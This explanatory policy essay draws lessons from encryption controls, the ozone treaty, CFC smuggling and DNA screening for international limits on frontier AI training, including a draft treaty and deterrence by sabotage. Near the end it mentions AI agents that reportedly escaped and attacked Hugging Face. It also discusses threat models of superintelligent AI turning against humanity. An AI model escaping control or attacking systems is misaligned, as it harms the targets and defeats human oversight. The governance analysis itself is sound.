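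Congress considered several bills to loosen the controls. One of them, the PROTECT Act of 1999, passed a Senate committee but went no further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In January 2000 the administration loosened the controls itself, allowing most customers other than foreign governments, armies and "nations of concern" to buy strong encryption. It kept the power to check sales to those buyers, and it still required a review of products before sale and reports after export, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

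The controls failed because officials could not stop people from copying programs, and foreign customers could buy encryption from other suppliers. Either problem alone might have been manageable. If American companies had been the only ones that knew how to write good encryption, leaks would still have mattered, but ordinary foreign businesses would have wanted a supplier who provided updates and support. Because hundreds of foreign companies were in the market, the controls mostly shifted sales from American companies to foreign ones.

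### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Every member of the United Nations has joined. Rich countries had to stop making CFCs for most uses by the end of 1995, and poorer countries by 2010.

A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could have kept a profitable CFC industry while other countries protected the ozone layer, so the treaty used trade restrictions to make staying out expensive. Members had to ban CFC imports from non-members starting on 1 January 1990, as the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* sets out, and later stopped exporting CFCs to non-members. A non-member that followed the same limits could be exempted. Non-members also faced the threat of restrictions on goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators,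 and possibly on goods made with them, such as electronics.

The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes South Korea as perhaps the most important example of how this worked. South Korea's production of these chemicals was growing rapidly, from 36 per cent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 per cent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it also exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, largely to countries that had joined the protocol. It joined in 1992. The following year, members decided that restricting goods merely made with CFCs wasn't feasible, in part because nobody can tell by looking at a circuit board whether it was cleaned with them. The threat of trade restrictions had worked on South Korea even though members could never have carried it out in full.

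Trade bans were not enough to make China and India join, because both had large home markets. They said they would join only if richer countries helped pay. The rich countries set up the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of complying. They agreed on $240 million for 1991–93, including $80 million for the accession of China and India, then $510 million for 1994–96 and $540 million for 1997–99. The OECD could not separate the effect of the money from that of the trade bans, but suggested that the fund first brought in the biggest developing countries, and that the market outside the treaty was then so small that the trade bans forced almost everyone else to join.

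When a country broke the treaty's rules, the other members first tried to help it comply. Russia was still making CFCs in 1996, after its deadline. Members recommended international funding and pressed it to limit exports, and Russian production ended in 2000 after foreign governments helped pay to close the plants. Chayes and Chayes, who blamed most treaty violations on inability to comply, would have expected this to work. But Downs, Rocke and Barsoom could reply that compliance turned out to be cheap. In 1986 the American chemical company DuPont, a major CFC producer, had announced that it could sell substitutes within about five years, and some electronics companies saved money by changing how they cleaned their products. Frontier training runs, unlike CFCs, have no cheap substitute.

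### The CFC black market

When CFC production stopped, millions of American cars still had air conditioners that needed the chemicals. Smugglers could buy CFCs for less than $2 a pound in countries such as India and Mexico and sell them for $13 to $20 in the United States, according to the Minnesota Daily's *Government cracks down on CFC smuggling*. A smuggler who buys at $2 and sells at $13 breaks even when officials seize 85 per cent of shipments. For the AI chips smuggled into China, the break-even seizure rate is between a third and a half.

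Officials fell far short of 85 per cent. They estimated that 20 million pounds (about 9,000 tonnes) of CFCs had entered the country illegally in the previous year, and they had confiscated 1.5 million pounds in total. *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that investigates environmental crime, describes the main route. Much of the material came from Russia through European brokers. The shipping papers listed a destination in Latin America or the Caribbean, where imports were legal, but the CFCs stayed in the United States. One Florida company brought in more than 3,000 tonnes this way, and its manager went to prison for five years. Other sellers labelled new CFCs as recycled, because the treaty did not limit trade in recycled material.

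In 1995 the US government formed a task force of customs officers, prosecutors, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency to combat the smuggling of ozone-depleting chemicals. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice* reported that smuggling then moved from Miami to the Mexican border. The prosecutions continued, and between 1998 and mid-2003, 119 defendants pleaded guilty or were convicted. Courts imposed a total of 76 years in prison and $40 million in fines. European enforcement was slower and more lenient. The director of Taifun, a German company that had imported about 1,000 tonnes of banned chemicals from China, got a suspended sentence and a fine of about €230,000. A customer in Belgium had exposed the company after noticing Chinese markings on cylinders of supposedly recycled German stock.

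By the late 1990s the Environmental Investigation Agency thought American prosecutions had become an effective deterrent. Demand was also shrinking because people were scrapping the old cars. In 1997 members of the treaty agreed that every country must license its imports and exports of these chemicals, so that customs officers could compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports.

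### How scientists found the illegal CFC-11

A larger violation began after CFC production was supposed to have ended everywhere. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) used air samples from remote measuring stations to show that the decline in the air's concentration of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, slowed by about half after 2012. Old foam still leaked the gas, but the decline should have sped up because countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

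Changes in the atmosphere can alter how quickly CFC-11 breaks down, so the researchers first had to consider whether they explained the measurements. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which suggested a new source in the north. From 2013, air samples in Hawaii with more CFC-11 also contained more of other industrial gases, and the wind had carried that air from eastern Asia. The team estimated that worldwide emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. Atmospheric changes might explain up to half of that rise. Faster leaks from old buildings seemed unlikely to explain the rest, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

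The Environmental Investigation Agency then contacted foam companies in China, and 18 of the 21 it interviewed confirmed that they used CFC-11. Officials in Shandong province had already warned of large-scale illegal production in a 2016 report. In 2019 Matt Rigby and colleagues traced the gas using stations in South Korea and Japan, which were close enough to detect pollution from particular regions. They found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly around Shandong and Hebei, which would be roughly half of the worldwide increase. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* noted that the study couldn't identify the industry responsible. Chinese authorities had by then closed some illegal plants.

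| | Worldwide emissions of CFC-11 (tonnes a year) | Eastern China (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 54,000 (2002–2012) | 7,200 (2008–2012) |
| During it | 67,000 (2014–2016) | About 15,000 (2014–2017) |
| After enforcement in China | 45,000 (2019–2020) | 5,000 (2019) |

The last worldwide figure is uncertain by 10,000 tonnes either way, but the decline in eastern China is clear. Scientists expect little delay in the ozone layer's recovery. However, Chinese foam may still contain up to 112,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11, which will leak out over decades.

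Illegal producers of CFC-11 operated for about five years before anyone published evidence of them, and the treaty's own reporting system never detected them. Scientists found the violation because CFC-11 drifts across borders, so they could measure it from Hawaii, South Korea and Japan without China's permission. China then enforced the rule itself. Its government had little to gain from protecting small foam companies that were using a cheap banned chemical, and it faced no penalty under the treaty.

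### DNA synthesis

Biologists can order DNA by sending its sequence to a company, and receive it by post. In 2009 several large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to check, before filling an order, whether the sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer is a genuine researcher.

The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but there is no official register to check this against. A few big companies could also account for most of the capacity while most companies do no screening. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, therefore set a goal for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests,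 because a promise to screen doesn't show that a company does it well.

Companies that don't screen DNA orders have an advantage over those that do. Suppose a supplier makes a $10 profit on a $100 order after spending $3 on screening. A rival that doesn't screen can charge $97 and still make $10, and it can ship sooner because no specialist has to look at unusual orders. Customers get nothing extra for the $3, since the benefit goes to the public. Suppliers that screen therefore have a commercial reason to want a mandate, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists industry backing among the reasons why support for a mandate has grown in the United States.

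The US government began with researchers it funds, requiring them in a 2024 framework to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 an executive order paused the framework and asked for a stronger version, according to the blog post *S3741 and the art of not dying*. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* notes that the order also called for enforcement mechanisms and a strategy to cover buyers without federal funding.

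The replacement policy took eighteen months, and the government published it on 5 November 2026. It makes federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it in a laboratory, from approved suppliers. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the policy will take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last stage should begin in October 2027. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to oversee it. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening, but said it was uncertain whether the institute would get the money to do the work.

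The policy works a little like the ozone treaty's trade rules. A supplier that won't screen loses federally funded laboratories as customers, which may well cost it more than screening at $3 an order. Foreign suppliers that want those customers have the same incentive to screen. Hopkins suggests that access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. Britain, the EU and New Zealand are taking steps of their own.

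The U.S. DNA screening policy still does not cover private buyers. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI urges Congress to include them. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require all suppliers with American customers to screen, with audits and fines of up to $750,000 for companies, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The bill had not passed by early December 2026.

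### Six cases compared

The table adds these three technologies to the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties.

| Case | Producers | Chokepoint | Chance of detection | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A dozen or so countries able to make the material | Enriched uranium and plutonium | High at declared sites, low at secret ones | From none to sanctions or war, depending on the country | Nine nuclear-armed countries, fewer than Kennedy feared |
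| Chemical weapons | About 5,000 industrial sites open to inspection | Partial: some ingredients | Fair for large plants, low for small ones | Usually weak, though Syria faced a threat of air strikes | 72,000 tonnes destroyed, several attacks since |
| Biological weapons | Thousands of laboratories and companies | None | Low, with no inspectors | None for the Soviet Union | Huge secret Soviet programme, few attacks |
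| Encryption | Hundreds of companies, and individuals | None | High for large American companies, low for copying online | Prosecution, rarely used | Some years' delay, then most limits dropped |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Probably a few dozen large producers | Chemical plants | High for large emissions, after years | Trade bans for non-members, prison for some smugglers | Production almost ended, despite two waves of cheating |
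| DNA synthesis | At least dozens of suppliers | Suppliers | Unknown | Loss of federally funded customers; fines only proposed | Too early to judge |

Six cases can't establish that control works when there is a chokepoint and fails when there isn't. They are in the table because they resemble AI and left good records, so they aren't a random sample. Even if each of the four middle columns held only a yes or a no, there would be sixteen possible combinations, and six cases could cover at most six of them. The table also leaves out violations that nobody discovered and other things that affected some outcomes, such as the cheap substitutes for CFCs and the incompetence of would-be biological attackers. The cases are more useful for suggesting what to look for in AI.

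Like uranium enrichment and CFC production, large-scale AI training needs big, expensive sites that few organisations can afford. But training releases nothing into the air that scientists in another country could detect. Compute providers are more like DNA suppliers, since those that didn't check their customers would have lower costs. A government might therefore start by refusing to buy computing power from providers that don't check.

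Of the three technologies, CFCs have the most in common with AI chips. Both are physical goods that come from a limited number of factories and cost much more where they are restricted, and smugglers have hidden the true destination of both. CFC smuggling declined partly because demand for CFCs fell. Demand for AI chips is growing very quickly, so a system for tracking them would have to work without the help of falling demand.

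Released weights most resemble PGP. Anyone can copy them, and Chinese developers offer their own, much as foreign companies offered encryption. An American developer could also argue, as Bernstein did, that publishing a model is speech. The argument is weaker for weights, which are billions of numbers that no person can read, but no higher court has settled it. Unlike PGP, which ran on any home computer, the largest open models require many users to rent computing power or pay a company to run the model for them. Governments can regulate the companies that provide these services, at least until models that fit on a home computer become as capable.

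## What can be done about countries that refuse to take part?

When the United States restricted encryption exports, foreign companies won customers that American companies could not serve. A country or developer that stays outside an AI agreement, or refuses to comply with it, could profit in a similar way. But it would need many chips to train a frontier model, and very few countries can supply them.

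### How many governments have to agree

Ten of the twelve developers known to have trained models above 10^25 FLOP are American or Chinese, so an agreement on frontier training needs at least those two governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

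Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the group AI Safety Connect, told 张 (2026) in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* that if one party chooses not to be bound, the others have little reason to slow down by themselves.

A few more governments could make catching up much harder, because they have power over the companies that supply everyone else.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Governments with power over them |
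|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC, with about 90 per cent of the market | Taiwan |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography (printing the finest circuits) | ASML, the only maker of the machines | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| China's separate supply chain | Huawei, SMIC, CXMT | China |

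The United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could together cut off almost any other country from new AI chips. Japan would be a useful sixth member, since its companies make chemicals and machines that the chip factories need. Including Taiwan would be awkward because China claims the island and would not sign a treaty with it as a state. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's acceptance of nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, even though it is outside the non-proliferation treaty.

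Cutting off the supply of new chips does nothing about existing ones. Epoch AI's estimates imply that countries other than the United States and China had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough in theory for more than 130 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP. American companies own many of these chips and could refuse to serve a banned customer, but a coalition would also want the cooperation of countries with large data centres, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates.

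How many governments must take part depends on the rule. The United States, China and the EU could impose testing on nearly all of today's frontier developers. A worldwide ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would need almost every country to take part, because a developer could break it with 290 H100s in 100 days.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* explains that a country could fail certification if its rules were too lax or it did not enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

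National regulators would still deal with the companies directly, so OpenAI would not have to show its code to a foreign inspector. The proposal leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence agencies. Trager and colleagues expected arms control to take longer, and thought civilian rules could be a testing ground for it.

Governments usually prefer to let others bear the burden of punishing a violator. To prevent this, the organization could, after some lead time, require members to write the trade bans into their own laws to be certified. A member that kept trading with a violator would then risk losing its certificate. Governments that wanted to spare the violator would have to agree to do so together.

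Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start and expand later, but its size matters. Suppose a country gains €2 billion a year from having no AI rules, but would lose €10 billion a year if all its trading partners shut out its AI goods. It would do better to join once the members account for more than a fifth of that trade. The EU or the United States alone could exceed that share for many countries, while a dozen small states might never reach it.

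The proposal borrows from international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, can't fine anyone, but it publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Kida and Paetzold, two economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that a country's capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when it goes on the list. Certification can evidently harm a country's economy even when no army or court enforces it.

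The import ban is the weak part because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified country's model to design a car. With open weights, even the carmaker may not know which models its suppliers used. Supporters of the ban could reply that the ozone treaty's trade threat worked on South Korea even though it was just as hard to carry out. Governments could also start with things they can check, such as chips and AI services sold online.

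Retaliation is a more serious problem. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its trade blacklist. In October China announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors, weapons and chipmaking machines. In November both governments suspended these measures for a year. Certification would probably work on a medium-sized country that depends on trade, but if China had no certificate, it could do a lot of damage in return. The United States might not qualify either, since it has no federal law that requires frontier developers to test their models.

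### Chips in return for compliance

A coalition can also reward countries for joining. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while non-members would normally be refused. To buy chipmaking machines, even a member would need the consent of both the United States and China, because it could join, build a factory and then leave. Trager and colleagues would add shared access to safe AI technology, and would offer poorer countries monitoring staff so that they could join cheaply.

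Such bargains can work. In 2024 the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems in a deal that gave it $1.5 billion from Microsoft and access to advanced American chips. G42 accepted because Chinese suppliers had nothing as good to offer. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration withdrew, would have made such bargains a worldwide system.

A seller loses most of its influence after delivery, and a buyer that fears being cut off will look for another supplier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips while they tried to develop their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought the companies were probably many years behind. Very few countries could attempt what China is doing, so supplying chips with conditions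 attached should remain effective against most potential holdouts for some time.

Scher and colleagues describe how manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence, which would preserve influence after the sale. This would make compliance much more secure, but a country would take a large risk by letting foreign officials switch off its hospitals' AI systems. According to Miailhe, many poorer countries already worry that AI will create a new kind of technological dependence.

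### A treaty that limits training

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI goes much further than certification. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They think the halt might have to last for decades.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
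| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Other training above 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, on site, and developers may use only approved methods |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared sites under monitoring, within 120 days |
| Making AI chips | Only in factories that inspectors can monitor |
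| Research on more efficient training, training outside monitored sites, or better AI chips | Controlled or banned |
| Leaving the treaty | 12 months' notice, and the country must give up or disable its large clusters |

Developers already train models that exceed the main limit. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

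The cluster limit follows from the training limits. With a fast number format and good efficiency, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Somebody with an unmonitored cluster of this size could therefore easily break the lower limit, but reaching the upper one would be impractical. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected.

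Members would normally start by imposing trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans on a holdout and appealing to the UN Security Council. If these measures failed, or in an emergency, any member with credible evidence could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and other members would agree not to retaliate. A country that had left the treaty or never joined could also be a target.

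The draft has a serious weakness when its two main members, the United States and China, suspect each other. They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council. Any member country could request a surprise inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours, but the council would have to approve the request unanimously, so either of the two could veto an inspection of its own sites. The chemical weapons treaty avoids this problem because an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it, and neither country in the dispute can vote.

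Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each of the two powers run its own verification effort, using spies, satellites and all the data the treaty's inspectors collect. A veto would also look suspicious. But a government still suspicious after a veto would have few options except sanctions and force. The council would review any strike afterwards, when the attacker could again use its veto.

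The usual objection to the draft is that neither government would sign it. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will doesn't exist, but say it would appear if leaders understood the danger. They also propose reaching the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. This is a reasonable answer for a document meant to be ready in a crisis, but governments would need to test whether the inspections work well before a crisis begins.

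### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect governments to stop each other's superintelligence projects without a treaty. A rival that builds superintelligence could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of it, and puts everyone in danger if it doesn't. Other powers would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, and fear of such an attack would deter bids for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

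*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. Its two conditions for stability are that each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it.

A simple calculation shows why both conditions matter. Let q be the probability that a suspected project is real and would succeed, L the loss to the rival government if it does, and C the cost of an attack, including any retaliation. The rival attacks when

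q × L > C.

If L is 100 and C is 20, the rival attacks once it thinks q is above 20 per cent. If C is only 2 for a cyberattack, a 2 per cent suspicion is enough, and governments would sabotage many harmless projects. If the only option is a missile strike on a nuclear power, C might be 150. The rival then wouldn't attack even if it were certain, so nobody would believe its threat.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a related objection. Developers could make their projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, which would leave missiles as the only threat and create a dangerously unstable situation. The paper still considers deterrence promising because it leads both sides to slow down, whereas in a race each side speeds up to stay ahead.

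Attacks on Iran's nuclear programme have had mixed results. A computer worm called Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them and went on enriching uranium. The 2025 bombing of Iranian nuclear sites did far more damage, but it also ended inspections at those sites. AI projects may be even harder to destroy because staff can copy a model to another building before an attack. Large data centres are easy to find, though, and depend on power lines and cooling equipment that are easy to damage.

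Deterrence by sabotage is also most credible against small holdouts, because the United States or China could attack them at little risk. But these countries are unlikely to build superintelligence first.

### False alarms and slow diplomacy

Strict enforcement gives governments more chances to attack by mistake. Suppose 2 per cent of suspected sites are breaking a treaty, and intelligence agencies identify 90 per cent of those but wrongly accuse 5 per cent of the innocent ones. Only about 27 per cent of their accusations would be right. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had, although UN inspectors were in the country and had asked for more time.

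Under the draft treaty, a government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the council then approved an inspection, inspectors could arrive about a day later. That is extremely fast for diplomacy, but large clusters could do a lot of computation in that time. Epoch AI's figures put SpaceX's Colossus 2 at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which in theory could perform 10^26 operations in two and a half days.

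Inspectors would already be stationed at a site like that, so the slower procedure matters mainly for secret sites. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days but would take 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. If models only become dangerous well above the limit, there may still be time to investigate.

Negotiating the rules can take years. The nuclear inspection powers that followed Iraq took six years to negotiate. If the compute required for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls about 700-fold in that time. A limit of 10^24 FLOP proposed at the start of six-year talks would then, by the end, allow models as capable as those that first required about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. The draft would let the head of its technical body change the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change.

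### Who would hold the power

Under the draft treaty, France's Mistral could not train a medium-sized model without written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector. It would also have to report all its training code and data to the treaty's technical body. Other countries could join the council if the United States and China agreed, but they could never outvote those two. American and Chinese officials could use this power to protect their own companies or to learn what everyone else was working on.

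The research bans would intrude more on people's lives. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and suggest that governments interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. A government that already watches its critics could also use these powers for other purposes. The draft does offer whistleblowers asylum abroad, but this would help only those who manage to leave.

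Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because without a treaty perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument is more convincing the more likely one thinks superintelligence is in the next few years. People who expect it soon may accept a good deal of surveillance to prevent it, but others would be giving up freedom to avoid a danger that may never arrive. That loss may also be hard to reverse, because officials rarely give up surveillance powers voluntarily.

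Certification would concentrate much less power, since national regulators would keep most of it. Trager and colleagues also want civil society and countries without frontier developers to have seats on the organization's board. But certification would do much less to stop a government from running a secret military project.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

No government has proposed anything like these treaties, but the United States and China have begun to talk. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In China's account, Xi told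 Trump that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

*Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had both rebuffed calls from the American tech sector to slow AI development. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

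In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even a modest channel could prevent some false alarms. If OpenAI's escaped agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Chinese officials might have mistaken the attack for an American government operation.

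Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. Bessent added that competition would continue, and that American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that China's record of the meeting is short and adds few details.

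A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers think it reflects the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. But an agreement to pause is only stable if both governments believe that racing is dangerous, and the essay is some evidence that people close to the Chinese leadership are starting to believe it.

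The UN process is broader and weaker. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue between governments, neither of which can make binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a stronger process, which the White House opposes. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI convention for signature in 2024, but it mainly covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and exempts national security.

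Miailhe thinks the United States and China should first monitor and respond to AI incidents together, then agree on limits concerning loss of control and criminal misuse, and bring in other countries later. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they still have to settle import duties and the future of their tariff truce.
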